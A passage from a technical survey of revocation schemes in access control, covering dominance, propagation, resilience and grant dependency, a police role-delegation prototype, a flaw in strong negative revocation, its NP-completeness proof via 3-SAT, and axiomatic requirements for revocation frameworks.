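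Cramer and Casini prefer a solution that they credit to the 2015 paper. The system erases A's grant to D but leaves D's own grants in the record, where they have no effect while D lacks a chain. If A later grants the right to D again, D's grant to E works as before. The connectivity property then holds only for active grants, not for the whole record, so the system has to look for a full chain whenever someone requests access.

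A drawback is that old grants can take effect again without anyone having considered them. If C rather than A grants the right to D a year later, E regains access too, although C may never have heard of E. The weak negative has the same drawback under positive first, so the drawback is no reason to prefer the weak negative. The prohibition has an advantage in a local revocation, where the system must later remove the replacement grant from A to E. The 2014 method attaches the label needed for this removal to the prohibition, whereas after a plain erasure the system would have to keep that information somewhere else.

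Cramer and Casini seem to be right about the definitions. Designers may still want a "suspend" command, but they do not need to count suspension as a kind of resilience.

### Ten combinations

Three values of dominance, two of propagation and two of resilience make twelve combinations. Excluding the two weak resilient ones, local and global, leaves ten. Cramer and Casini also change how the system records these ten. Only the two weak schemes still erase a grant. The other eight, four of which are non-resilient, all use prohibitions.

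Their example of why one principal should not be able to erase another's grant carries over to Graph 1 if O gives B the power to override everyone. B uses it for a strong global delete against D, which erases A's grant. O later decides that B cannot be trusted with this power and takes it away. D still has no access because A's grant is gone. No record of that grant remains, so someone has to notice the loss and make a new one. If B had issued a prohibition instead, it would lapse with B's power and A's grant would take effect again.

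Later grants override a non-resilient prohibition, so the system must record which came first. The 2015 framework puts a timestamp on every record. Cramer and Casini consider this wasteful, since most of the ordering that timestamps preserve does not affect who has access, and they replace timestamps with shields. A shield pairs a grant with an earlier non-resilient prohibition against the same principal, and protects the grant from that prohibition.

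Suppose A issues a non-resilient prohibition against D in Graph 2, choosing the value that overrides dependent grantors. The grants from A and C to D both become inactive. When C grants the right again the next day, the system adds a shield between C's new grant and A's prohibition, and D regains access. D's access on each day is the same as it would have been after a strong delete, but the prohibition leaves A's original grant in the record, where it could become active again if A withdrew the prohibition.

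For the strong revocations of Cramer and Casini, resilience becomes a choice between two kinds of prohibition, and the revoker only has to decide whether later grants should take effect.

### Authority in signed certificates

The schemes described so far rely on a shared record that the system can edit. Firozabadi and Sergot's *Revocation schemes for delegated authorities* (2002) applies the classification to a framework in which certificates confer authority. A certificate is a signed statement that gives its recipient either access or the authority to issue further certificates. Their *Revocation in the privilege calculus* (2003) adds a set of logical rules, written as a program, for working out which privileges the certificates and revocations have created or destroyed. In both papers, they find that resilience does not apply to the framework, propagation is straightforward to specify,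 and dominance can be encoded but raises further questions.

The first finding probably arises because the calculus works only with certificates and revocations, and neither is a standing prohibition against a person. A also cannot erase a signed certificate once D has a copy, and can only issue a revocation that cancels it. If C then signs a new certificate for D, A's revocation does not apply to it, because the revocation refers to the old certificate. The revoker therefore cannot choose between deletion and prohibition.

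Propagation depends on what a certificate gives its recipient. Aucher and colleagues distinguish two kinds of delegation, both found in earlier work on authority certificates. In the first, the recipient gets a privilege of its own, which can outlast the grantor's. In the second, the recipient acts only on the grantor's behalf and depends on the grantor's privilege.

A certificate system could offer both local and global revocation by choosing when an issuer must hold authority. Suppose D signed a certificate for E before A revoked D's authority. If D only needs authority at the time of signing, E keeps access, so the revocation is local and A does not have to replace D as grantor. If D must still have authority when E requests access, E loses access and the revocation is global. The first option requires reliable dates, since D could otherwise backdate certificates signed after the revocation.

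Dominance is harder because it depends on certificates that the revoker and the verifier may never have seen. To decide whether A's revocation should override C's certificate to D, the verifier must know whether C has any chain that avoids A. Aucher and colleagues note that in highly distributed systems it can be extremely difficult even to ensure in advance that every grantor has the authority it claims. D can present the certificates that support its request, and has good reason to look for a chain that avoids A. But the verifier must also learn of A's revocation, which D has no reason to mention.

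Some systems do not need to distribute revocations. In SPKI/SDSI, a certificate system that Aucher and colleagues discuss, revocation usually means letting short-lived certificates expire. D then loses access unless someone renews its certificate, even if the verifier receives no message from A. However, D keeps access until the current certificate expires, and another issuer with the necessary authority can still sign a new one.

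## Who may revoke: a police information system and the fourth dimension

Propagation, dominance and resilience describe what a revocation does, but not who may carry it out. Grant dependency specifies whether only the grantor may revoke a grant or others may too. It comes from research on role-based access control and is not part of the 2001 classification.

### How the fourth dimension arose

In a role-based system, a security officer assigns users to roles such as professor or secretary, making them original members of those roles. If the system supports delegation, an original member can delegate the role to someone else, who becomes a delegated member. *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) lists nine characteristics of such delegations, including whether they are temporary and whether the recipient may pass the role on. Another is grant dependency, which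 determines whether only the member who delegated the role can revoke it (grant-dependent) or any original member of the role can (grant-independent).

This definition is slightly older than the 2001 classification. In a dissertation with the same title as the 2000 paper, Barka (2002) keeps grant dependency separate from the three choices in the 2001 classification.

*A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) combined the two in a model called RDM2000. The model has no negative authorizations, so it does not need to distinguish deletion from prohibition. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced resilience with grant dependency, which again gives eight types, though not the same eight as in 2001. They considered the earlier schemes insufficient for roles, partly because those schemes lacked grant-independent revocation and delegations that expire.

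By 2008, researchers working on role-based delegation had added resilience back to the classification and kept grant dependency. The four dimensions have two options each, which gives sixteen types of revocation, with names such as "dependent weak local delete" and "independent weak global negative".

### Delegation among police officers

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype of RDM2000 for a police department that runs projects on local crime problems. Officers work on these projects around the clock and would often have to wait if every role change needed a security officer. Each project has a lead officer, participants, reporters and outside collaborators, and a director coordinates the projects. The roles form a hierarchy in which members of a senior role also have the permissions of the roles below it. Zhang and colleagues limit users to humans, although they note that the concept could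 include autonomous agents.

In the example, John is a director who wants Cathy and her staff to help with a difficult project. He delegates the role of lead officer on Project 1 to Cathy, and the role of collaborator on Project 2 to David. Cathy then delegates the role of collaborator on Project 1 to Mark and Lewis. The model records each delegation as a link between two pairs, such as ((John, director), (Cathy, lead officer)), which shows both the role John acted in and the role he delegated. A series of links that starts from an original member is a delegation path, and all the paths from the same original membership form a delegation tree.

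Every delegation needs a policy that permits it. Under a policy (r, c, n), a member of role r may delegate that role, or one below it, to anyone who meets condition c, as long as the delegation path has at most n steps. The delegator also decides each time whether the recipient may pass the role on.

Under grant-dependent rules, John can revoke only Cathy and David, and Cathy can revoke Mark and Lewis. Under grant-independent rules, John can revoke all four, while Cathy can still revoke only Mark and Lewis. Each role in the model has its own setting, and the default is grant-dependent.

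However, Zhang and colleagues define grant independence in two ways. In their prose, any original member of the delegating role may revoke, much as in Barka and Sandhu. In their formal definition, anyone earlier in the delegation path may revoke, and their table of who may revoke whom follows this version. Deloris, an original lead officer on Project 1, could revoke under the prose definition but not the formal one, because she is an original member of the role in which Cathy acted but is not on the path from John to Mark.

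| Person to remove | Grant-dependent | Grant-independent, formal definition | Grant-independent, prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy or David | John | John | John and any other original director |
| Mark or Lewis | Cathy | John and Cathy | John, Deloris and any other original lead officer on Project 1 or director |

John appears in the last column for Mark because a director also counts as a member of the roles below director. Cathy does not appear there, because she is lead officer only by delegation. The default setting would still let her revoke Mark's delegation, because she made it.

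The logical rule for enforcing grant-independent revocation, as printed, matches neither version. It requires the revoker u to have an active role and some pair (u″, r″) to be on the target's path, but it does not require u and u″ to be the same person. Because such a pair always exists, the rule, taken literally, lets anyone with an active role revoke any delegation open to grant-independent revocation. Replacing (u″, r″) with the revoker's own pair (u, r) would make the rule match the formal definition.

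### Removing only Mark

Suppose Mark misuses the project's records while Cathy is off duty. Under grant-independent rules, John revokes Mark's role and nothing else changes.

Under grant-dependent rules John cannot do this directly, but he can get around them. He first revokes Cathy's role without a cascade, which is this model's name for a local revocation. This leaves Mark and Lewis without a delegator, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the revoker take over, as in the local deletions of 2001. John then becomes the delegator of both, so he can revoke Mark's role and make Cathy lead officer again. John remains Lewis's delegator, however, so Cathy can no longer revoke Lewis's role under the default setting.

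The takeover also moves Mark from two steps below John to one. Suppose policy lets collaborators delegate along paths of up to two steps, and Cathy gave Mark the right to delegate. If John revoked Cathy's role but not Mark's, Mark could then delegate to another person, which the limit would have prevented before.

John could instead revoke Cathy's role with a cascade, which also removes Mark and Lewis. A grant-dependent revocation can therefore end delegations that the revoker did not make. Zhang and colleagues build the cascade from one explicit revocation, against Cathy, and implicit grant-independent revocations against everyone below her. Only the first step has to satisfy the grant-dependent rule, so John may remove Mark along with Cathy but may not revoke Mark alone.

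### Permission to act and the effect of acting

Grant dependency determines whether a revocation may go ahead, while the other three choices determine its effect. When John revokes Cathy's role, for example, both settings of grant dependency allow it and the result is the same. The sixteen types treat all four choices alike, but they are better understood as eight effects, each with two possible rules for who may cause it.

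The two kinds of choice still affect each other. Suppose the department allows longer paths, and Mark has delegated his role to a fifth officer, Nina. John uses a grant-independent revocation without a cascade to remove only Mark. If John takes over as Nina's delegator, her path no longer includes Cathy, so she would keep her role even if John later removed Cathy with a cascade. If Cathy takes over instead, Nina would lose her role in that cascade. A grant-dependent revocation does not raise the question of whether the revoker or the delegator takes over, because they are the same person.

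Grant independence would also make the strong deletion of 2001 more useful to an owner. In Graph 2 with the extra grant from B to D, a strong delete by A leaves D with access. A strong delete by O would override B as well, but O has made no grant to D, so O has nothing to delete under a grant-dependent rule. Under a grant-independent rule, O could use a strong delete directly against D, and A, B and C would keep their rights.

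This last example does not apply to RDM2000, where "strong" has a different meaning. Under the model's assumptions, nobody can receive a role they already hold, so a revoked user cannot keep the role's permissions through a second grant of it, but can keep them through a senior role. If Cathy is lead officer and later becomes a delegated director too, a weak revocation by John removes only the lead officer role, which changes little because directors have all the permissions of lead officers. A strong revocation also removes her from the senior roles that include the one John is revoking.

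Both kinds of strong revocation aim to remove access that would otherwise survive by another route, but they differ in what happens when some of it cannot be removed. The strong delete of 2001 leaves in place any grant it cannot override. In RDM2000, each further removal needs its own authorization, and the whole revocation may have no effect if one authorization fails. If another director made Cathy a director, John is not on that delegation path and cannot revoke the role under the formal definition, so Cathy might keep both roles. Under the prose version, John could remove her from both because he is an original director.

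### Eager and lazy enforcement

A cascade may have to reach many people, and RDM2000 allows two ways to carry it out. With eager enforcement, the system follows every path below Cathy and removes Mark and Lewis at once. With lazy enforcement, it removes only Cathy. When Mark next tries to activate his role, the system checks each membership on his path, finds that Cathy's is no longer valid, and removes him.

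Zhang and colleagues consider the eager approach difficult in a distributed system because of the computation it requires. The work grows with the number of people below Cathy, whereas a lazy check follows only one path, whose length the policy limits. With a limit of two steps, the check on Mark covers three memberships, however many other people Cathy has brought in. But the system must repeat the check each time someone activates a delegated role. The police prototype does this when an officer selects a role at the start of a session.

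According to Zhang and colleagues, the delay does not expose the system to timing attacks, because the system makes the check when a role is activated. This is true if Mark activates his role after the revocation. If he activated it an hour before, his session is already open, and the rule for individual requests requires only that the role be active in the session and include the permission. Mark would keep access until the session ended. Eager enforcement has the same gap unless the system also closes open sessions. Checking the path at every request would remove the gap but require more processing.

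Lazy enforcement also leaves unsupported delegations in the record, which the connectivity property of the 2001 classification forbids. Suppose John revokes Cathy's role with a cascade on Monday and delegates it to her again on Friday. If Mark tries to activate his role on Wednesday, the system removes him, and Cathy has to delegate to him again. If he is on leave all week, his delegation path may look intact when he returns, because the model identifies Cathy's membership only by her name and role. Mark's access could then depend on when he last logged in. Giving each delegation its own identifier would prevent this.

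### Expiry as automatic revocation

A delegation can also end without anyone acting. In Barka and Sandhu's basic model, from *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, the delegator sets a time limit on every delegation, and the system revokes the role when the time is up. This works even if the delegator is away, and the system need not track who delegated the role. But the delegator may set too long or too short a limit, and a delegated member who misbehaves could do great harm before it expires, so the model also lets any original member revoke the role earlier. Wang and Osborn (2006), in *Delegation in the Role Graph Model*, attach an expiry time to each delegation, along with a limit on further delegation and any other conditions.

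In RDM2000 a time limit is optional, and a delegation without one lasts until someone revokes it. A delegator who sets a limit must also choose the type of revocation that takes effect when it expires. In an example from the prototype, Deloris delegates the project participant role for 30 days to Daniel, a reserve officer temporarily on her team. She lets him pass the role on, and chooses a weak, grant-dependent, non-cascading revocation for when the 30 days end.

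The 30 days therefore limit Daniel's access, but not necessarily the access of anyone below him in the delegation chain. If policy allowed Daniel to delegate the role and he did so without a time limit, his recipient would keep it after he lost it. Deloris could prevent this by choosing a cascade. The system could also refuse any delegation that would outlast the delegator's own access, but then the recipient would lose access on the same day as Daniel even if Deloris wanted the work to continue.

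### The case for each setting

Barka and Sandhu's main argument for grant independence is that if a delegated member abuses a role, any original member can revoke the delegation immediately, whereas under grant-dependent rules everyone has to wait for the delegator to act. Their argument against it is that original members may come into conflict when one removes a person another has chosen. Grant dependence avoids this conflict and makes revocation easier to control.

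It also creates more work for the system, which must record who delegated each role and decide what happens when that person leaves. In the 2000 framework, if Alice delegates a role to Bob, who delegates it to Charlie, both lose it when Alice does. They also lose it if Bob loses the original role that qualified him for the delegation, even though Alice has revoked nothing. Zhang and colleagues left the effect of removing an original member to future work. Barka and Sandhu add that if a person can receive the same role from several members, under grant-dependent rules each of them would have to revoke it before the person lost access.

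Grant independence also has a weakness in RDM2000, because the model has no prohibitions. Suppose the prose version applies and Deloris removes Mark. Cathy can delegate the role to him again the next day. She may not know that she is overruling Deloris, since the prototype notifies only the two users in a transaction, presumably Deloris and Mark. The power to remove someone else's delegate is of limited use in an emergency if the delegator can restore access immediately, which is a reason to prefer the sixteen types to the eight of 2003. But if Deloris can issue a lasting prohibition, the system also needs a rule about who may lift it.

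For the police department, the argument for a quick reaction seems stronger, at least for roles that give access to sensitive records. Mark can open those records at any hour, and Cathy is not always on duty. Besides Cathy, the formal definition lets only John revoke the role, and he may be off duty too. The prose version adds Deloris, which makes it more likely that someone can act. If Deloris is wrong about Mark, Cathy can delegate the role to him again, but nobody can take back records he has already copied. The argument is weaker for a role that an officer may need during an urgent call, since a mistaken revocation could do harm before anyone corrects it.

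## Two supervisors who distrust the same person: a security hole and the cost of closing it

Two superiors may act separately against the same person, and the system must then combine their decisions. In 2016 Cramer and colleagues showed that the 2001 classification and the 2011 version by Aucher and colleagues both do this incorrectly for strong negative revocations. A person can have access even though every chain to that person contains someone who has prohibited that access. A simple rule corrects the error, but a system that follows it may take extremely long to decide whether someone has access.

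### How both prohibitions fail

The counterexample has five principals. Every grant carries the right to pass access on, and the paper's owner, A, appears here as O.

- Graph 3: O → B, O → C, B → D, C → D, D → E. B and C each issue a prohibition against E.

B and C could be two supervisors who both trust D. D trusts E, but neither supervisor does. Each uses the strong global negative against E, which should override any grantor whose authority depends on the revoker. The right can reach E only by the chains O, B, D, E and O, C, D, E. Each chain includes a supervisor who revoked, so E should have no access.

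Under the 2001 definition, B's prohibition disables D's grant to E only if D is not independent of B. D is independent of B because the chain O, C, D avoids B, so B's prohibition does not disable the grant. C's prohibition does not disable it either, because the chain O, B, D avoids C. Nothing else disables the grant, so E has access.

The 2011 version gives the same result for a different reason. It would add a prohibition in D's name only if D depended on B or C, and it treats D as independent of both. B's and C's own prohibitions block only direct grants from B and C to E, and no such grants exist.

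Both definitions handle a single prohibition correctly. If only B objected, E would rightly keep access through C. The error comes from testing the prohibitions one at a time. D is independent of B only because of C, who has also rejected E, and independent of C only because of B.

In the 2011 version, the outcome also depends on the order of events, so the same grants and decisions can give opposite results. Suppose C grants the right to D only after B has prohibited E. When B acts, D has no chain that avoids B, so the system adds a prohibition from D against E. That prohibition remains after C's grant, and E has no access whether or not C objects.

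Cramer and colleagues discuss only prohibitions, but strong deletions have the same weakness. Suppose B and C had also granted the right to E directly, and each now makes a strong delete against E. B's deletion leaves D's grant in place because D has a chain through C, and C's deletion leaves it in place because D has a chain through B, so E keeps access through D. This is harder to correct than with prohibitions because B's deletion leaves no record of the objection to consult when C acts.

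### Good chains

Cramer and colleagues first extend independence from a single principal to a set of principals. D is independent of the set {B, C} only if it has an active chain that avoids both. It has none, so the two prohibitions together disable D's grant to E. (The 2011 formula for a rooted chain already has room for a set of principals to avoid, but the 2011 definition of independence only ever puts one principal in it.)

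They then state the repair in terms of whole chains, a definition they take from their 2015 logic of trust. A sequence of principals v₀, …, vₙ is a good chain if:

- v₀ is the owner;
- each member has granted the right to the next;
- no member has prohibited itself or anyone later in the chain.

A principal has access if and only if a good chain ends at that principal. In Graph 3, B's prohibition spoils the chain O, B, D, E, and C's prohibition spoils the chain O, C, D, E, so E has no access. D still has access because nobody has prohibited D. If C withdraws its prohibition, the chain O, C, D, E becomes good and E gains access, even though B still prohibits it.

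Cramer and colleagues present the two versions of the repair as the same idea, but they can give different results. Extend Graph 3 by one principal and change the target of C's prohibition:

- Graph 4: the grants of Graph 3, and E → F. B prohibits E, and C prohibits F.

E has access through the good chain O, C, D, E. Under the first version, F has access if E has an active chain that avoids C. The chain O, B, D, E avoids C, and all its grants are active, including D's grant to E, which stays active because C supports D. F therefore has access.

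But no good chain reaches F. The chain O, B, D, E, F contains B, who has prohibited E, and the chain O, C, D, E, F contains C, who has prohibited F. Denying access seems right because B does not accept E, so E's right comes only from C, and C has rejected F. The first version closes the hole in Graph 3 but leaves this one open.

The first version takes little computation to apply. If the grants form no circles, the system can work outward from the owner and decide each grant with one search. This shortcut does not work for the good-chain rule, because knowing that E has access is not enough to decide about F. The system must also know which chains can carry the right to E, and there may be very many. With twenty levels of two principals each, where everyone grants the right to both principals on the next level, forty principals and an owner produce more than a million chains.

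### From access to logic

Cramer and colleagues proved that deciding access under the good-chain rule is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Here the evidence is a good chain, which takes quadratic time to check. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.

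Checking evidence can be much easier than finding it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Computational Complexity's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have a fast method or none does. The P versus NP problem is to determine which. It was still open in early December 2026, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

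To show that access is NP-hard, Cramer and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. Their example has two clauses:

(a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ a₃) ∧ (¬a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ ¬a₃)

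They build a delegation graph in which one principal, SAT₂, has access exactly when the formula has a solution. The upper part of the graph has two principals for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The lower part has three principals for each clause, one for each literal. The grants are:

- O → a₁ and ¬a₁;
- a₁ and ¬a₁ each → a₂ and ¬a₂;
- a₂ and ¬a₂ each → a₃ and ¬a₃;
- a₃ and ¬a₃ each → SAT₀;
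- SAT₀ → l₁₁, l₁₂ and l₁₃, each of which → SAT₁;
- SAT₁ → l₂₁, l₂₂ and l₂₃, each of which → SAT₂.

Any chain from O to SAT₀ passes through exactly one of a₁ and ¬a₁, and likewise for the other two variables, so it encodes an assignment of truth values. For example, a chain through a₁, ¬a₂ and a₃ makes a₁ and a₃ true and a₂ false. Below SAT₀, the chain must pass through one literal of each clause, and the prohibitions block the literals that this assignment makes false.

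| Principal | Literal it stands for | Who prohibits it |
|---|---|---|
| l₁₁ | a₁ | ¬a₁ |
| l₁₂ | a₂ | ¬a₂ |
| l₁₃ | a₃ | ¬a₃ |
| l₂₁ | ¬a₁ | a₁ |
| l₂₂ | a₂ | ¬a₂ |
| l₂₃ | ¬a₃ | a₃ |

The chain that starts O, a₁, ¬a₂, a₃, SAT₀ can continue through l₁₁, because only ¬a₁ has prohibited l₁₁ and ¬a₁ is not in the chain. This matches the first clause, which is true because a₁ is true. The chain cannot continue past SAT₁, because a₁ has prohibited l₂₁, ¬a₂ has prohibited l₂₂ and a₃ has prohibited l₂₃, and all three principals are in the chain. This matches the second clause, which is false under this assignment.

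If the chain passes through a₂ instead of ¬a₂, nobody in it has prohibited l₂₂. The chain O, a₁, a₂, a₃, SAT₀, l₁₁, SAT₁, l₂₂, SAT₂ is good, so SAT₂ has access and the formula has a solution. Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula. The graph has 72 chains from O to SAT₂, and 16 of them are good.

The same construction works for any 3-SAT formula. Each clause adds at most ten principals: six for its variables, three for its literals and one SAT principal. O and SAT₀ add two more, so a formula with k clauses needs at most 10k + 2 principals. Because the graph stays this small, a fast way to decide access would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, and with it every other problem in NP.

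Graph 4 is a small version of this construction, in which B and C represent the two values of one variable. A good chain can reach E only if it avoids B, and can continue to F only if it avoids C, but every chain must pass through B or C.

The 2001 and 2011 definitions need only quadratic time. But under them, no prohibition in the two-clause graph disables any grant, because SAT₀ and SAT₁ are independent of each variable's "true" principal through its "false" one, and vice versa. SAT₂ would therefore have access even if the formula had no solution.

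### Which records are hard

The proof shows that some delegation graphs are hard, but not how often an organization would meet one. Graph 3 belongs to an easy case, in which the only prohibitions are against the person asking for access. The system can then remove everyone who issued one and look for any chain among the rest. Prohibitions against people in the middle of a chain make the problem difficult, because a route that avoids one prohibition may run into another further down.

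A closely related graph problem gives a more exact answer. *Complexity of the path avoiding forbidden pairs problem revisited* (Kováč, 2011) studies directed graphs without cycles in which certain pairs of points are forbidden. The task is to find a path between two given points that contains at most one member of each pair. If the grants in a record form no cycles, finding a good chain is the same task, where each forbidden pair consists of a principal who has issued a prohibition and the target of that prohibition.

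The difficulty of this problem depends on how the prohibited pairs overlap. If the principals are listed so that every grant goes from an earlier one to a later one, two pairs cross when the second begins between the ends of the first and finishes beyond it. If no pairs cross, solving the problem takes no longer than multiplying two matrices of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each principal. If pairs may cross, the problem is NP-hard even when no pair lies entirely inside another. *Almost Disjoint Paths and Separating by Forbidden Pairs* (2022) mentions another easy case, in which the pairs have certain symmetries.

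In Graph 4, the two prohibitions cross if B comes before C in the list, but not if C comes first. In the two-clause graph, the prohibition from ¬a₁ against l₁₁ crosses the one from ¬a₂ against l₂₂ in every permitted order, because ¬a₁ must come before ¬a₂ and l₁₁ before l₂₂.

An organization could in theory forbid crossing prohibitions, but it would then have to tell a supervisor that their objection is not allowed because someone else has objected elsewhere. Cramer and colleagues propose restricting the chains instead.

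### Limiting the length of chains

Their first proposal is to limit every chain to at most m principals, where m is fixed. The system can then try every sequence of at most m principals and check whether it is a good chain from the owner to the person asking for access. With n principals there are fewer than m·nᵐ such sequences, and because m is fixed, each check takes at most constant time. The running time is therefore O(nᵐ), meaning it grows at most in proportion to nᵐ.

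This is polynomial but can still be slow. For 100 principals and a limit of four, nᵐ is 100 million. In practice a system would follow only existing grants. If nobody has made more than ten grants, at most 1,000 chains of four principals start from the owner.

The limit on chain length must apply to the whole system. Cramer and colleagues note that frameworks such as RDM2000 let owners choose any limit, however high, so they don't guarantee polynomial time. In the 3-SAT construction, the chains lengthen as the formula grows, which a fixed limit would prevent.

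A short limit also prevents legitimate delegation. The chains to E in Graph 3 contain four principals, so a limit of three would exclude E even if both supervisors approved.

### One direct superior for each principal

The second proposal arranges the principals in a rooted tree, with the owner at the top and exactly one path down to each of the others. Only a principal's direct superior may grant it the right, so that superior must consent. Any superior may prohibit the principal from having the right, which allows a quick reaction when the direct superior is away, as grant-independent revocation did for the police department.

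With this arrangement, only one chain can lead to any principal, so the system doesn't have to search for one. Suppose a chief executive owns a file, and the chain runs from the chief executive to a department head, a team leader and then an engineer. To decide whether the engineer has access, the system checks that all three grants exist, then checks the six pairs of superior and subordinate for prohibitions. In general, the time is at most quadratic in the principal's depth, which is the number of steps from the owner, and doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the company.

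The situation in Graph 3 cannot arise in such a tree, because D would have only one direct superior. Every grantor depends on everyone above it, so a superior's prohibition always reaches everyone below.

A company satisfies the condition if everyone below the chief executive has exactly one boss. So does a group of programs in which each one receives its rights only from the program that launched it. Different rights can have different trees, so an employee with two managers could still fit if one handled access to payroll data and the other access to project files.

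The condition fails when two principals can grant the same right to a third. This happens when an employee reports to two managers who share responsibility for the same files, or when a deputy may approve access during a manager's holiday. It also happens when two AI workflows delegate the same right to one specialist agent. The documentation for iSHARE, a framework for sharing data between organizations, describes two delegation paths that meet at one party, which then delegates further. A second path can be useful because access may survive the loss of the first, but it also allows a security hole like the one in Graph 3.

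Local revocation can break the tree too. If the department head removed only the team leader and took over as the engineer's grantor, the new grant would skip a level, so the company would have to move the engineer up in the hierarchy at the same time. Cramer and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only global revocations.

A reorganization needs similar care because it can invalidate a prohibition. Suppose the department head has prohibited the engineer from holding the right, and the engineer then moves to another department. The old head is no longer the engineer's superior, so the prohibition breaks the rule and must be removed. The new team leader can then grant the engineer the right, unless the chief executive or someone in the new department repeats the prohibition. Cramer and colleagues allow the hierarchy to change over time but do not say what happens to old prohibitions.

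### Referring each objection to the owner

Their last proposal restricts neither the length nor the shape of chains. It assumes that someone who issues a prohibition normally has an objective reason for it, so B should be able to convince the owner, who can then issue a prohibition too. Because every chain starts with the owner, the owner's prohibition spoils every chain to E and makes B's prohibition unnecessary.

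B can still act at once, which matters if E is about to misuse the right. B then reports its reasons to the owner, who either replaces B's prohibition or has it removed. Cramer and colleagues call a record stable when the owner has issued every prohibition in it, and unstable otherwise. The record should be stable most of the time.

In a stable record, a good chain is one that avoids everyone the owner has prohibited. The system keeps a list of the principals with access and stores one good chain for each. When the owner prohibits E, the system removes everyone whose stored chain contains E. It then looks for other chains, restoring access to anyone who has a grant from a principal still on the list, unless the owner has prohibited them.

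The system makes these updates before anyone asks for access, so it can usually answer a request immediately. Cramer and colleagues give a worst-case update time that is cubic in the number of principals, but they report no measured running times. A search outward from the owner that skips prohibited principals would take at most quadratic time, because it looks at each grant only once.

As printed, the rule for new grants adds a principal to the list when someone already on it grants them the right, without checking whether the owner has prohibited that principal. If O had prohibited E, a new grant from C would therefore give E access again. The step that looks for replacement chains includes this check, so the omission is probably a slip, but a system that copied the rule would lose the resilience that the prohibition was supposed to provide.

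The hard problem returns while the record is unstable. Cramer and colleagues suggest using a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, and dealing first with anyone waiting for access. If the record is large and complicated, that person may still have to wait until the owner has ruled on the objection.

Recent theoretical progress does not shorten this wait. Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables, but faster than any polynomial. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than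 exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that such algorithms will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in practical SAT solvers.

Referring objections to the owner also changes what a supervisor can decide. Under the good-chain rule, if only B distrusts E in Graph 3, E keeps access through C. With referral, E loses access if the owner endorses B's objection, even if C still trusts E. If the owner rejects the objection, B's prohibition disappears and the right can also reach E through B. B can no longer refuse to support E while leaving C free to support E. That is acceptable when the objection rests on facts the owner can judge, such as evidence that E leaked a file, but harder to justify when the supervisors could reasonably disagree, for example about whether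 E has enough experience to use the file.

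## Testing the schemes against simple requirements

The good-chain rule fixes a fault that one counterexample exposed, but the repaired schemes could have other faults that nobody has found yet. Cramer and Casini therefore used the axiomatic method of social choice theory, which Ambrossio traces to the study of electoral systems. They listed the requirements that any sensible set of revocation schemes should meet, then checked the existing schemes against them.

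### Three failures

They started from three cases in which the 2001 schemes go wrong. All three fit Graph 1, whose grants are O → A, O → B, A → C, A → D and D → E.

Suppose D is about to grant a right to C, who already has it from A, and A is about to revoke D's right with a strong global delete. If A acts first, C is unaffected. If D acts first, A's deletion removes D's grant to C and then A's own grant to C, because it also overrides dependent grantors further down. C then loses the right only because D granted it again. A weak global delete would have let C keep the right. Cramer and Casini argue that the strong one should too, since the two are supposed to differ only in how they treat other grants to D, and D has none.

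The executable rules of 2014 have this fault, but some other versions of the classification do not. Under the numbered steps in the same paper by Cramer and colleagues, A's grant to C survives because C never loses the right to delegate. The grant also survives under the program of Aucher and colleagues.

The order of two revocations can also decide whether E has access. Suppose A wants to delete its grant to D globally, while O wants to bar D with a strong local negative, which should not affect E. If O acts first, E receives a replacement grant from O. E's access is then more secure than before, because it no longer depends on A and survives A's deletion. If A acts first, the deletion also removes D's grant to E, so O has nothing to replace and E has no access.

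The last case is that of a discredited revoker, B, whose deletion of A's grant to D outlasts B's power to override everyone.

### The four requirements

A revocation framework is a complete set of rules for granting and revoking. Cramer and Casini describe such a framework only by its input and output. The input is a profile Π, which lists all grants and revocations in order. The output F(Π) is the set of principals who then have access.

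The requirements do not mention the record of grants, because each framework keeps a different one. Two profiles can give the same people access and still lead to different results later. For example, a deletion and a prohibition have different results once someone makes a new grant.

In the formulas below, Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩ is the profile Π followed by the action a. The expression revoke(i, j, x, d, p, r) means that i revokes permission x from j with dominance d, propagation p and resilience r. The permission can be access, the right to delegate or the power to override every grantor.

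- Locality: a local revocation changes nobody's access except the target's.
  F(Π ⊕ ⟨revoke(i, j, x, d, local, r)⟩) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j}
- Resilience Indifference: immediately after a revocation, it makes no difference whether the revocation was resilient.
  F(Π ⊕ ⟨revoke(i, j, x, d, p, resilient)⟩) = F(Π ⊕ ⟨revoke(i, j, x, d, p, non-resilient)⟩)
- Access from Revocation: a revocation a gives nobody access, unless it takes away the power to override every grantor.
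  F(Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩) ⊆ F(Π)
- Timing Indifference: two consecutive actions can change places without affecting the outcome, under conditions given below.
  F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₁, a₂⟩ ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₂, a₁⟩ ⊕ Π₂)

Resilience Indifference holds because resilience concerns only later grants, and immediately after a revocation there are none.

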